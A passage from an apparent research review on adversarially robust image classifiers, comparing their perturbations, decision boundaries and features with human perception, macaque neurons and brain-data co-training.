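The researchers compared a standard ResNet-50 with versions trained at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They used each network to alter images, moving them either away from their correct class or towards a chosen class. In an online experiment, 119 people saw each image for 200 milliseconds and picked one of nine animal categories. The analysis corrected for each person's rate of careless answers.

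After a change of size 30 guided by the network trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original category. When the change targeted a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Changes of the same size guided by the standard network had almost no effect on people. Blending in a photograph of the target category, with the same limit on the total change, didn't work either.

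The effect was much the same at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds. It also occurred when the starting images were unlike the photographs in the training set. People chose the target category 55% of the time when the changes started from miscellaneous internet pictures, and 70% of the time when they started from noise.

As in Ren and Bashivan's study of V4, a moderate amount of adversarial training worked best. With the network trained at a budget of 3, an image change of 9 was enough for people to choose the target category more than 10% of the time. With the network trained at 10, it took a change of 11, and the network trained at 1 was much less effective. Networks trained against L∞ attacks were less effective than those trained against L2 attacks.

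People may ignore the perturbations that fool standard networks, but they are sensitive to other changes of the same size, many of which the robust network found. The same laboratory later used this approach to control neurons in monkeys' inferior temporal (IT) cortex.

People were still less sensitive than robust networks, and a change typically had to be about twice as large to reduce their recognition by the same amount. Gaziv and colleagues made this comparison using a second robust network, trained in the same way from different initial weights, because an attack always works best on the network it was computed for.

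Changing an image so that people see a different category also doesn't show that people and the network have the same boundary between the two categories. If a network adds clear bird features to a picture of a dog, people may call the result a bird even if the network would have classified it as one after a much smaller change. Images that fall between the two categories are a better test of whether the boundaries match.

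### Images on which two networks disagree

In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) asked people to classify images that two networks put in different classes. A person can't agree with both networks, so every answer is evidence against at least one. The experimenter doesn't need to know the correct class in advance, as they usually would for an adversarial attack.

The original experiments used handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. When one network was robust and the other was standard, people tended to agree with the robust one. When both were robust, the search often produced images that people could not recognise. A network that confidently labels such an image is clearly not responding as a person would, but this is little evidence about whether it distinguishes cats from dogs as people do, because classifiers learn to tell objects from one another and not from meaningless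 patterns.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, avoided this problem by searching only among images from BigGAN, a network that generates pictures resembling ImageNet photographs. BigGAN turns 128 random numbers and a mixture of classes into an image. For two classifiers f and g, with different target classes A and B, the search minimised

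−log f(A | x) − log g(B | x)

where f(A | x) is the probability that the first classifier assigns to class A for image x, and g(B | x) is the second classifier's probability for class B. The sum is near zero only if both classifiers are almost certain of their different answers.

The search used an evolutionary algorithm, which generates 22 candidates at a time and concentrates the next round around the best ones. It needs no gradients, which matters because a gradient-based search may find a network's non-robust features more easily than its other weaknesses.

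The four classifiers were two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, and two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-L. All were adversarially trained with an L∞ budget of 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. They classified 71% to 80% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly, and 42% to 62% under a strong attack. The researchers kept the three most controversial images for each combination of the six possible classifier pairs and 56 ordered class pairs, such as lion and race car, giving 1,008 images.

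Sixty people each judged 168 images, and every image received ten judgments. They chose between the two target classes and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| A person and a classifier, on images made to target that classifier | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| A person and the majority of other people, on those images | 85.0% to 86.8% |
| A person and the same four classifiers, on images made with the other classifiers | 64.6% to 72.0% |
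| A person and 17 further robust classifiers, on all images | 67.3% on average |
| Two of those 17 classifiers | 67.2% on average |
| Two people | 81.3% on average |

Even on images where all ten people gave the same answer, the four classifiers agreed with them only 45% to 55% of the time. The result was similar for answers that people said they were certain of. Ambiguous images therefore do not explain the low agreement in the first row.

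People and classifiers agreed slightly more when Reznik and colleagues took confidence into account. Their score, which ranges from −1 to 1, gave more weight to images on which a person or a classifier strongly preferred one class. The two convolutional networks scored 0.10 and 0.15, significantly above zero but far below the agreement between people. The two transformers did not score significantly above zero.

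### What agreement at chance means

Each image targeted two of the four classifiers, and those two always gave opposite answers, so each human answer matched exactly one of them. Each classifier was a target for the same number of images, so the four classifiers' average agreement with people had to be 50%, however good or bad they were.

Any one classifier's agreement with people was not fixed in this way. If one had classified the images as people do, it could have agreed with them about 86% of the time, and the other three would have averaged 38%. Reznik and colleagues confirmed this by simulation, replacing the human answers with answers drawn from one classifier's predictions and adding enough variability to match the disagreement between real people. That classifier then scored between 85.5% and 87.9% on its own images, depending on which of the four it was.

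The real scores therefore show that none of the four classifiers is much closer to people than the others. They don't show how far all four are from people, since four equally good classifiers would also score 50% each. The search readily found images that people agree on but one of the classifiers gets confidently wrong, which counts against all four. Eight runs per combination were enough to produce 991 of the 1,008 images.

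The 17 further classifiers, from RobustBench, give a better estimate of the general gap between robust networks and people, because nobody used them to make or select the images. They agreed with people 60.7% to 73.2% of the time, well above chance but 14 percentage points less often, on average, than people agreed with one another. Neither accuracy on unaltered photographs nor accuracy under attack predicted which of them agreed with people most. Feather and colleagues found the same pattern for metamers of adversarially trained networks.

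On these images, the robust classifiers' agreement with each other was 67.2%, no higher than their agreement with people. They also disagreed with each other more than people did. Klabunde and colleagues had already found that robust networks can have similar representations but make different predictions. But the researchers had selected these images because two robust networks disagreed about them, which probably lowers agreement among other robust networks too. All of these figures would be higher on ordinary photographs.

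Reznik and colleagues tested no standard networks on their images, so their results don't show whether adversarial training brings a classifier closer to people. The study also covers only one kind of robustness. Gaziv and colleagues found that L∞ training produced weaker effects on people than L2 training, so networks trained against L2 attacks might do better on these images.

### Why robustness leaves distant boundaries free

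Adversarial training constrains a network's outputs only within the perturbation budget around each training photograph. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, an L∞ budget of 4 allows an L2 change of at most 6.1, while two ImageNet photographs are typically 130 apart. Most of the space between photographs is therefore outside the constrained region, and the network's outputs there depend on how it generalises.

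A made-up example with one dimension shows how this can produce the pattern that Reznik and colleagues found. Suppose cat photographs are at 0, dog photographs are at 10, and an attack can move a photograph by at most 1. A boundary anywhere between 1 and 9 classifies every attacked photograph correctly. One network has its boundary at 2, another at 8, and a person at 5. The two networks are perfectly accurate and robust, but they disagree about every image between 2 and 8. The person agrees with the second network from 2 to 5 and with the first from 5 to 8, so each network agrees with the person on half of these controversial images. A third network with its boundary at 4 would agree with the person on five-sixths of them, which is why classifiers that the search did not target can do better.

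The example also explains Gaziv and colleagues' results. Moving a cat photograph from 0 to 9 changes the answers of the person and all three networks, even though their boundaries differ. A robust network can therefore be used to find a direction that changes what people see, even if it doesn't accurately predict how far the image must move. If a perturbation has to be twice as large for people as for a robust network, the boundary for people is farther away in that direction.

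More adversarial training of the same kind might not move these boundaries. A larger budget would constrain more of the space, but networks lose accuracy as the budget grows. Reznik and colleagues suggest training classifiers to model what images of each class look like, not just how to tell the classes apart. Such classifiers predicted human judgments better in the 2020 experiments on digits and CIFAR-10, but nobody has tested them on controversial images at the scale of ImageNet.

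### How many kinds of image a network accepts

A network's answers far from photographs can also differ from people's in another way, by confidently assigning a class to images that no person would put there. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how varied these images are. For each class, they considered the set of all images to which a network gives a probability above 0.9. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the probability passed the threshold. They then computed the effective dimension of the samples, roughly the number of directions in which they vary:

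d = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

where λⱼ is the variance along the jth principal direction.

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. The photographs in one class have an effective dimension of about 10, while the images that a standard network assigned to that class varied in almost every possible way, with an effective dimension of about 3,060. Across 18 networks, the dimension fell as accuracy under attack rose, but it was still about 250 in the most robust networks. On ImageNet, the dimension was above 130,000 for a standard ResNet-50 and lower for robust networks, compared with about 20 for photographs.

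Salvatore and colleagues call the gap exponential misalignment because the volume of a set typically grows exponentially with its dimension. They also propose that it explains why adversarial examples exist. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every image, so a small change is enough to reach it. In a simplified model where the set is an ellipsoid, the expected squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50 as the dimension rises from near zero to 3,072. The distances they measured in real networks also shrank as the dimension grew. This supports the geometric account, but it doesn't show that higher dimension causes the shorter distances, since training a network to resist attack could itself push the sets away from photographs and lower their dimension.

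The study had no human participants, so the comparison with people is less direct than the name suggests. It uses the dimension of photographs as its figure for people, but people also recognise drawings, tinted pictures and noisy ones. Adding random noise with as much variance as the photographs would raise a dimension of 10 to about 40, and people would still recognise many of the noisy photographs. This hardly affects the comparison with standard networks, but it makes the gap between people and the most robust networks less dramatic.

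The fixed threshold may also exaggerate the difference between robust and standard networks. When robust networks classify a CIFAR-10 photograph correctly, they typically give the correct class a probability of only 60% to 70%, while standard networks often give it 95% or more. A threshold of 0.9 therefore excludes many real photographs of a class from a robust network's set, which might partly explain the set's lower dimension.

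The samples suggest that the change is real but limited to the most robust networks. Samples from a network with 43% accuracy under attack still looked like noise for every class. In a network with 71% accuracy under attack, the samples for horse, dog and deer were recognisable, but most other samples were not. The horse, dog and deer classes had dimensions between 80 and 140.

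## Attacks on neurons and networks trained on brain data

In recordings from macaque IT, single neurons were about as sensitive to small perturbations as the units of robust networks. This contradicts an assumption in the usual argument for robust networks as models of the brain, that neurons barely respond to perturbations people don't notice.

If the same assumption is right, training networks to respond as a brain does might make them robust. Networks trained this way have become somewhat more robust, but in several of the experiments training on scrambled brain data also helped.

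### Attacking neurons in IT

Nobody can follow a gradient through a monkey's brain, as an attack on a network does. Random perturbations are a poor substitute, because an image can change in so many directions that a random one is almost never close to the worst. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, attacked a model of the neurons instead and improved the model every day:

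1. Take a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an L2 budget of 2, and add a linear layer with 21 outputs, one for each recording site in IT.
2. For each site, run projected gradient descent on this model to find the perturbation that should raise the response most and the one that should lower it most. Keep whichever has the larger predicted effect.
3. Show a monkey the original and perturbed photographs for 100 milliseconds each, in random order, and count the spikes.
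4. Retrain the whole model on the responses, and repeat with new photographs the next day.

The linear layer started with random weights, so the first day's attacks weren't aimed at any real site. From the second day to the sixth, the effect of a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1 grew 2.7 times.

Neurons fire in spikes per second, while a network's units have arbitrary scales. To compare them, Guo and colleagues divided the average effect of an attack by σ, the standard deviation of the site's or unit's response across unaltered photographs:

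sensitivity(ε) = E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of | r(x + δ) − r(x) | ] / σ

A neuron's response varies even when the image stays the same, so an attack with no effect would still produce an average absolute difference above zero. They therefore counted a change as positive if it went in the direction the previous day's model had predicted and as negative otherwise, so that random changes would cancel out.

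In a standard ResNet-50, attacks changed the responses of units in the layer before the output by more than ten times σ on average. The IT sites were about a tenth as sensitive. Units in two robust networks, trained with an L2 budget of 3, were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites. The IT sites' true sensitivity could be higher than measured, because the attacks on them relied on an imperfect model, whereas the attacks on units used the network itself and kept the best of 100 runs.

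These perturbations were very small. Turning a single pixel from black to white is an L2 change of 1.73. For perturbations of size 1, people who saw the original and perturbed images in quick succession could tell whether the two were identical only 51% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

Slightly larger perturbations reversed the neurons' preferences. The researchers took photographs from the category that each site responded to least, such as dogs, and perturbed them to raise the response. A perturbation of size 4.0 was enough, on average, to match the site's response to its favourite category. At size 10, the sites fired at 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the favourite category, but the images usually didn't look like that category.

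IT neurons therefore respond to patterns that a small perturbation can reverse, at least in the one monkey tested. This weakens the argument that a network should discard such patterns to resemble the brain. The result doesn't show that robust networks and IT respond to the same patterns, since two systems can be equally sensitive to different ones.

The choice of starting model is better evidence of a resemblance. Guo and colleagues compared layers of ResNet-50s trained at different budgets by their CKA with IT, by how well they predicted IT responses, and by how well attacks on them transferred to IT without any fitting. The same layer of the network with a budget of 2 scored best on all three tests. A moderate budget also worked best in Ren and Bashivan's study of V4. With larger budgets, the layer most similar to IT was generally deeper in the network, so this shift could look like a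 worse match if only one fixed layer is compared.

### How perception could be more stable than single neurons

Guo and colleagues offer two explanations for the contrast between sensitive neurons and apparently stable perception. Primates' object recognition may be less robust than people think. Alternatively, the population of neurons or a later brain area may correct the errors of single neurons.

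Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo changed people's answers by altering images, which is some evidence that human perception is less stable than commonly believed. But this took an L2 change of at least about 9, more than twice what it took to overturn the preference of a typical IT site, so perception still seems to be more stable than single neurons.

Averaging could produce this difference without any mechanism for correcting errors. Suppose that 100 neurons all respond more to dogs than to cats, and that a later area judges the category from their average. Each neuron is sensitive to a different pattern of pixels, perpendicular to all the others, and an attack with a given L2 budget can change any one neuron by 1 unit. To change the average as much as possible, the attack has to spread its budget over all 100 patterns. This leaves a tenth of the budget for each, so every neuron changes by 0.1, and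 so does the average. The difference between dogs and cats is as large in the average as in a single neuron, so the average is ten times harder to attack.

Averaging helps only if the neurons are sensitive to different patterns. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues changed the activity of one IT site while leaving others nearly unchanged, which suggests that the patterns do differ from site to site.

### Changing how neurons and people classify faces

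Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, had already attacked neurons as a population. They altered photographs of human faces so that viewers would take them for monkey faces. Two macaques looked at the images while electrodes recorded from face patches in IT, and people sorted the same images into categories. The macaques had no task, so the researchers used a linear classifier to infer the category from their neural activity. The classifier was 98% accurate on unaltered faces.

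One method of altering the images used a generative network that translates human faces into monkey faces. Another attacked an encoding model, which the researchers had built from a standard ResNet-101 and fitted to 22 neurons. As controls, they degraded the images with noise or blur, or applied the same alterations upside down. At the largest change they allowed, the results were:

| Alteration of human faces | Neurons classified as seeing a monkey face | People who reported a monkey face |
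|---|---|---|
| Best targeted method | 21% (generative network) | 64% (encoding model) |
| Best control | 16% (generative network's changes, upside down) | 14% (degraded image) |

Strikingly, attacks computed for a model of monkey neurons clearly affected people. Their effect on neurons was hardly larger than the control's. Attacks computed for an ensemble of 14 standard networks barely affected either.

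For images of 224 by 224 pixels, the changes had an L2 size between 21 and 43, roughly ten times what Guo and colleagues needed to overturn the preference of a single site. This would be expected if populations are harder to attack than single neurons, but Yuan and colleagues also used a much weaker attack. They fitted their model once, and it explained only about 40% of the variance in the neurons' responses, whereas Guo and colleagues refined theirs over six days. A population attack with a refined model could narrow the gap considerably.

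Yuan and colleagues also report that people tolerated over 100 times more change than standard networks did. They measured change as the mean squared difference between pixels. For human faces turned into monkey faces, people reached 50% errors at 750 and networks at 2.1. L2 size is proportional to the square root of this measure, so the L2 ratio is about 19, or about 11 for monkey faces turned into human ones. The researchers acknowledge that even these ratios favour people, since attacks on networks are far easier to optimize. Gaziv and colleagues found a ratio of only about two between people and robust networks.

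### Training a network to match mouse visual cortex

If brains are more robust than standard networks, training on brain data might help a network learn which features to use. Li, Brendel and colleagues tried this in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (2019). They used mice because they could record from about 8,000 neurons at a time in a mouse's V1. The mice saw 5,100 grayscale photographs, most of them only once.

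Single responses were too noisy to use directly, so Li and colleagues first trained a small network to predict them and used its predictions instead. For every pair of images, they computed the similarity S of the two predicted responses, a cosine between −1 and 1. They then trained a ResNet-18 to classify CIFAR-10 in grayscale while giving the mouse images the same similarities:

L = L_classification + α [ arctanh(S_network) − arctanh(S_neural) ]²

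The constant α sets how much the second part counts. The arctanh function stretches the scale near its ends, so a difference between 0.90 and 0.95 counts for more than one between 0 and 0.05. The network's similarity was a weighted average over five layers, with weights learned during training. A fairly early layer dominated the average.

The network trained with mouse brain data classified noisy images much better than the same network trained without it. At the highest level of random noise, it was right about 50% of the time, compared with about 20%. Li and colleagues also measured the smallest perturbation that would make each network misclassify an image, and report that mouse data improved robustness to these attacks.

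They expected this because they assumed that neurons respond similarly to an image and its adversarial version. The attacks on IT neurons make that assumption doubtful. Mouse responses to unaltered photographs also contain no direct information about adversarial perturbations, so any benefit has to come from the features that the network learns in order to reproduce those responses.

### Macaque IT and human brain scans

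Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, used data from a later stage of vision, the inferior temporal cortex (IT). They started from CORnet-S, a network designed to imitate the stages of primate vision and already trained on ImageNet. They added a term to the classification loss that favours a high CKA between a late layer of the network and recordings from macaque IT. The network became more similar to IT, even for monkeys and images left out of training. It also matched human behaviour more closely and was more robust to attacks.

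Guo and colleagues' measurements give a reason to expect such a gain, since the IT sites were about a tenth as sensitive as the units of a standard network. They also suggest a limit, because network units exactly as sensitive as the IT sites would be no more robust than those of adversarially trained networks already are.

To find out which stage of vision helps most, Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, trained separate networks on seven areas of the human brain. They mainly used one person's scans from the Natural Scenes Dataset. As Li and colleagues had done, they first trained a network to predict the responses of each area. This predictor, g, could then supply responses to any image. They trained a ResNet-18 on 50 classes of ImageNet, with an extra output layer h for the brain responses, to minimize

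L_classification + α ‖ h(x) − g(x) ‖²

They tested the networks with L∞ attacks over a range of budgets, for example 0.015 of the pixel range, or about 4 on the scale of 0 to 255. All seven networks trained on brain data withstood attack better than the networks trained without it. Training on V1 or V2 helped least, V4 helped more, and three later areas helped still more. The greatest gain came from TO, an area on the side of the brain that responds to motion and may help represent three-dimensional shape. The order was the same with four other kinds of attack and similar with brain data from three other people. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-100.

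This order might partly reflect data quality. TO had the strongest signal and the most accurate predictor, so Shao and colleagues can't say whether its advantage comes from what the area represents. They also report accuracy under attack as a share of each network's accuracy on unaltered images, which shows how much accuracy an attack removes but not how many attacked images the network classifies correctly.

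### EEG and several areas at once

Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity from the scalp. It is much cheaper than brain scanning and follows activity over milliseconds, but it locates that activity only roughly. Guo, Choksi and colleagues (2024), in *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models*, used recordings from 10 people who had viewed 16,540 photographs of objects. They trained ResNet-50s to classify the photographs and to predict the signal from 17 electrodes at 100 points in time. The loss was

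L_EEG / (2δ₁²) + L_classification / (2δ₂²) + log δ₁ + log δ₂

Training adjusts δ₁ and δ₂, which balance the two tasks, along with the network's weights. The logarithms prevent training from reducing both tasks' contributions to the loss to zero.

Under L2 attacks with budgets of up to 1, and under L∞ attacks, the networks trained with EEG were consistently but only modestly more accurate than one trained without it. Across 720 networks that differed in design, starting weights and whose EEG they used, robustness gains correlated with how well the network predicted the signal around 100 milliseconds after the image appeared (correlations of 0.53 to 0.61). The information in the signal may make a network robust, but the correlation could also come from differences in which layers fed the EEG prediction. A design that connects more layers could predict EEG better and constrain the classifier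 more, whatever the signal contained.

Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell (2026), in *Monkey upload*, matched three stages of a small network, CORnet-Z, to V1, V4 and IT at the same time. The recordings came from 166, 88 and 168 macaque neurons or recording sites. They didn't test adversarial attacks. Instead they used 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise, fog and compression, on the small photographs of CIFAR-100. They compared three losses for matching the network to the recordings:

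- **Deep canonical correlation analysis** transforms both sets of responses to make them correlate as strongly as possible. It brought no significant improvement on any corruption.
- **InfoNCE** makes the network's response to an image more similar to the brain's response to that image than to its responses to other images. It helped with changes in contrast.
- **VICReg** pulls the two responses to each image together while keeping the responses varied and stopping different outputs from duplicating each other. It helped with contrast, saturation, fog and frost.

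Data from three brain areas helped with only four of 19 corruptions. The network was also weak, with only about 45% accuracy on unaltered images. A better one might have benefited more, or it might have had less room to improve.

### Would any smoothing do?

A network can become more robust by responding less steeply to changes in its input. Suppose the score for the correct class is 2 points ahead, and the worst perturbation of size 1 reduces that lead by 4 points. An attack of size 0.5 can then cause an error. If training halves the steepness and leaves the lead unchanged, the attack has to be twice as large. Any extra task that discourages steep responses could improve robustness in this way, whether or not it uses brain data.

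Most of the groups therefore repeated their training with data that no longer corresponded to the images, or with targets that did not come from a brain.

| Brain data | Control | Effect of the control |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse V1 | Shuffled similarities between images | Improved accuracy on noisy images, but less than real data |
| Mouse V1 | Similarities from a layer of VGG-19, a standard network | The same |
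| Human brain scans | Predicted responses to a different, randomly chosen image | No clear gain |
| Human brain scans | Outputs of an untrained network | No clear gain |
| Human EEG | Shuffled EEG, or random numbers | Improved robustness, but less than real EEG |
| Macaque V1, V4 and IT | Shuffled recordings | Depended on the loss |

Part of the gain in the mouse and EEG studies is evidently not specific to brain data. According to Jain and colleagues, a 2020 experiment on macaque V1 by Federer and colleagues had already found comparable benefits when noise with similar statistics replaced the recordings.

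The brain scans look like an exception, possibly because of how Shao and colleagues scrambled the data. They paired each photograph with the response to a new random image every time, so a network can do no better than predict the average response for every photograph, which it can learn without changing its features. In the scrambled EEG data, each photograph kept the same wrong response, so training could push the network to fit those responses, which would constrain its features.

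In Jain and colleagues' experiments, shuffling the recordings made no difference with InfoNCE, so the one improvement with that loss could easily be unrelated to the recordings' content. With VICReg, shuffling lowered accuracy on 9 of the 19 corruptions, which is better evidence that the content matters. With canonical correlation analysis, shuffling lowered accuracy on all 19, but real recordings hadn't helped with that loss, so the drop shows only that the wrong recordings do harm.

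Shao and colleagues tested the smoothing explanation most directly. They trained five networks with different amounts of weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. This penalty also made the networks smoother and more robust. The brain-trained networks were more resistant than equally smooth weight-decay networks to attacks computed for an ordinary network. They were also more likely to classify an image by shape when its shape and texture came from different objects.

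The result for shape suggests that brain data does more than smooth a network. The result for attacks is harder to interpret, because an attack transfers best to networks that resemble the one it was computed on. The weight-decay networks had representations very similar to the ordinary network's, but the brain-trained networks did not, so the attack might have failed on them even if they were no more robust. Comparing networks of equal smoothness, with attacks computed for each one, would show whether the brain-trained networks are more robust or the attack transferred poorly to them.

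Replacing the brain predictor with a network trained on another sensible task would also help. Shao and colleagues' controls contained no useful information about the images, so they can't show whether the useful information has to come from a brain. Li and colleagues did address this by comparing mouse V1 with VGG-19. V1 helped more, though the published comparison is for random noise.

### Brain-likeness and robustness in existing networks

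Another approach is to check whether networks that happen to be more like human and monkey vision are also more robust. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) did this in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, using 118 networks and 106 Brain-Score benchmarks in an earlier version and 144 networks and 105 benchmarks in the final one. The benchmarks measure the match to neural recordings, agreement with human behaviour, and recognition of ordinary or altered images.

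They measured robustness with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that doesn't rely on gradients alone. They used small L∞ budgets of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 on a scale of 0 to 255 so that standard networks would still differ in accuracy. Reznik and colleagues trained their classifiers with a much larger budget of 4. The table gives the share of variation in robustness that each average score explains in the final version.

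| Average score | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 | Budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match to neural recordings | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Match to human behaviour | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Recognition of ordinary and altered images | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

The relationship is weak at every budget and nearly disappears at the largest. In the first version, the match to neural recordings explained up to 13% and was significant at all three budgets, so adding networks weakened the relationship. Some of the remaining relationship at the smallest budget may just reflect accuracy. A network that misclassifies the original image also fails under attack, so more accurate networks appear more robust when the attack is very mild.

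The relationship with robustness varied widely between benchmarks. At the largest budget, predicting responses to natural textures in V2 correlated most strongly with robustness among the neural benchmarks. Networks that classified objects by shape instead of texture were also more robust. Agreement with human behaviour often correlated negatively with robustness at the two larger budgets, as did several benchmarks based on human brain scans. The brain-scan result is surprising because training on brain scans made Shao and colleagues' networks more robust. With 105 benchmarks, about five would reach significance at each budget by chance, so the general pattern is more reliable than the result for any single benchmark.

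Hoak and colleagues had to leave out seven networks that begin with a fixed imitation of V1, because AutoAttack could not run on them properly. They suspect that earlier tests overestimated the robustness of these networks. A purely gradient-based test makes a network look robust if its gradients are useless for finding adversarial images, even when such images exist nearby. One of the best-known examples of brain-inspired robustness is therefore in doubt, although AutoAttack's failure to run doesn't show that these networks are fragile.

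When the researchers mapped the networks by their benchmark scores, the robust ones formed a tight cluster, while the others were scattered. They conclude that fragile networks can have many different score profiles but robust ones tend to share one, and they propose training networks to match it. The cluster fits the claim that robust networks resemble one another. However, some of the networks were adversarially trained, which could have caused both their robustness and their shared profile. In that case, training a network to match the profile might not make it robust.

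Running AutoAttack on the network that Parthasarathy and colleagues trained layer by layer could help settle this, because that network matches V2's responses to textures without adversarial training.

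## What adversarial training changes in the features, and whether people can interpret them

If robust networks have similar representations, working out what one has learned might also help explain the others. This would be most useful if people could recognise the features involved. In 2018 and 2019, researchers reported that people could, mainly because images made with robust networks looked meaningful. We need separate evidence to conclude that single units in these networks respond to things people can name, or that other robust networks have units for the same things.

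### Gradients that follow edges

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, computed the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, which measures how much a small change to that pixel would affect the loss. Plotted as images, these gradients looked like noise for standard networks but followed edges and other visible parts of the object for robust networks, with no processing beyond rescaling and clipping extreme values.

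They also followed the gradient much further than in training. On a version of ImageNet that groups animals into a few broad classes, they trained the robust networks with an L2 budget of 1, then let an attack change the image by an L2 distance of 40. Attacks on robust networks produced images that looked like another class, while attacks on standard networks produced noisy versions of the original.

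A standard network's gradient can look like noise even if the network relies on visible features. Suppose a network uses an outline, whose strength is 5 in pictures of cats and −5 in pictures of dogs, and a faint texture, whose strength is 0.1 or −0.1. Changing either strength by 1 takes an L2 change of 1. For each feature to add one point to the "cat" score, the network has to multiply the outline's strength by 0.2 and the texture's by 10. The gradient is therefore 50 times larger for the texture, and a picture of it shows almost nothing else. An L2 change of 0.2 reverses the texture but weakens the outline by only 4%, so adversarial training with changes of that size makes the network stop using the texture. The gradient then shows only the outline, even though the network also used the outline before adversarial training.

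The same reasoning applies to image inversion, which searches for an image whose features match those of a target image. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) inverted images through standard and robust ResNet-50s. With a standard network, the finished image often still looked like the starting image. With a robust one, it resembled the target, even when the search started from noise or the target belonged to a class absent from the training set.

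Engstrom and colleagues then limited how much they could change the starting image. A small change could bring a standard network's representation close to the target's, but a robust network required a change far larger than the changes allowed during training. Adversarial training therefore affects the representation well beyond the small region around each photograph that it directly constrains.

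Beyond a certain point, making a network more robust can make its gradients look less meaningful. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) compared networks' gradients with a separate estimate of the score, the direction that most rapidly increases an image's probability under the distribution of natural images. On CIFAR-10, the perceptual similarity between the two rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then fell. On small ImageNet images, excessively robust networks lost both accuracy and perceptual similarity.

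### From whole layers to single units

Inversion matches the activations of a whole layer, so it reveals little about any one unit. Let R(x) be a layer's activations for image x, and Q any rotation of them. Then

‖Q R(x) − Q R(x′)‖ = ‖R(x) − R(x′)‖

and inversion has the same solutions before and after the rotation. But the units can change completely. If one unit responds only to fur and another only to ears, a rotation by 45 degrees turns them into two units that each respond to a mixture of fur and ears. A layer of such mixtures would produce inverted images just as recognisable as those from a layer of units that people can name. The same limit applies to the metamers that Feather and colleagues showed to people, and to CKA and Procrustes distance, which also disregard rotation. Two robust networks could score 1 on CKA without having a single unit in common.

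Engstrom and colleagues also looked at single units, using feature visualization. This method adjusts an image to maximize one unit's activation:

max over δ of R(x₀ + δ)ᵢ

where x₀ is the starting image and i the unit. In the robust network, this produced easily recognisable features, and a given unit produced the same one from different starting images. The feature also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most. In the standard network, the results were mostly meaningless unless the researchers constrained the search to favour natural-looking images, and even then people could seldom recognise them.

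The researchers judged these images by eye. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a 2020 review of robustness research, pointed out that claims about robust networks' alignment with people rested mostly on visualizations, and that nobody had yet studied this alignment in depth.

### Testing whether people can identify units

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, compared nine networks, including a robust ResNet-50, in a large experiment with people recruited online. They picked 84 units at random from each network, and 30 people judged each unit. Each person saw nine images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs they thought would activate it more. Someone guessing would be right half the time.

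The 18 example images were either photographs or synthetic images made by feature visualization. With synthetic images, people did substantially better on the robust ResNet-50 than on the standard one. Their scores on it were also significantly higher than on every other network tested this way except GoogLeNet, a much older design. The researchers did not make synthetic images for the two vision transformers. With photographs, people scored about 80% on every network, and most differences between networks were not significant. Photographs helped far more than synthetic images, even for the robust network.

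The robust network's advantage therefore seems to come more from its synthetic images than from its units. If each of its units responded to one nameable thing, and each unit in standard networks to several, people should also have done better on the robust network with photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that none of the design choices they compared made single units more interpretable.

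However, the test used only the photographs that activated each unit most or least. A unit can respond to several different things even if its top photographs all show the same one. Zimmermann and colleagues made the task harder for the standard ResNet-50 and a CLIP ResNet-50 by choosing the two new photographs from slightly less extreme activations, and people's scores dropped sharply. They did not run this version on the robust network, so their results don't show whether its units remain easier or harder to identify when their activation is less extreme.

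### Are non-robust features real?

How much adversarial training should help people interpret features depends on what it removes. Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as real patterns in photographs that predict the label. Li, Wang and colleagues object in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) that these patterns are useful only under one training objective.

Following the earlier method, they used image inversion to make one set of training images containing mainly robust features and another containing mainly non-robust ones. They then trained new networks on each set with four objectives: classification with labels, contrastive learning, filling in hidden patches of an image, and removing added noise. They trained a linear classifier on each network's representation and divided its accuracy by that of a classifier whose network had learned from ordinary photographs.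 On CIFAR-10, this ratio was at least 0.79 for robust features under every objective, but it fell to 0.31 for non-robust features under the worst one. Attacks computed for a network trained with one objective rarely fooled networks trained with another.

These results show that non-robust features depend on the objective, but they don't show that photographs lack such features. A network that fills in hidden patches learns by reducing errors in pixel values. In the example with the outline and the texture, leaving out the outline causes 2,500 times as much squared error as leaving out the texture. Training would therefore do little to make the network represent the texture, even if the texture predicted the label perfectly. Li and colleagues also extracted the non-robust features from a network trained with labels, and a network trained another way might have non-robust features of its own.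 However, the robust features also came from a label-trained network, and they were useful under all four objectives.

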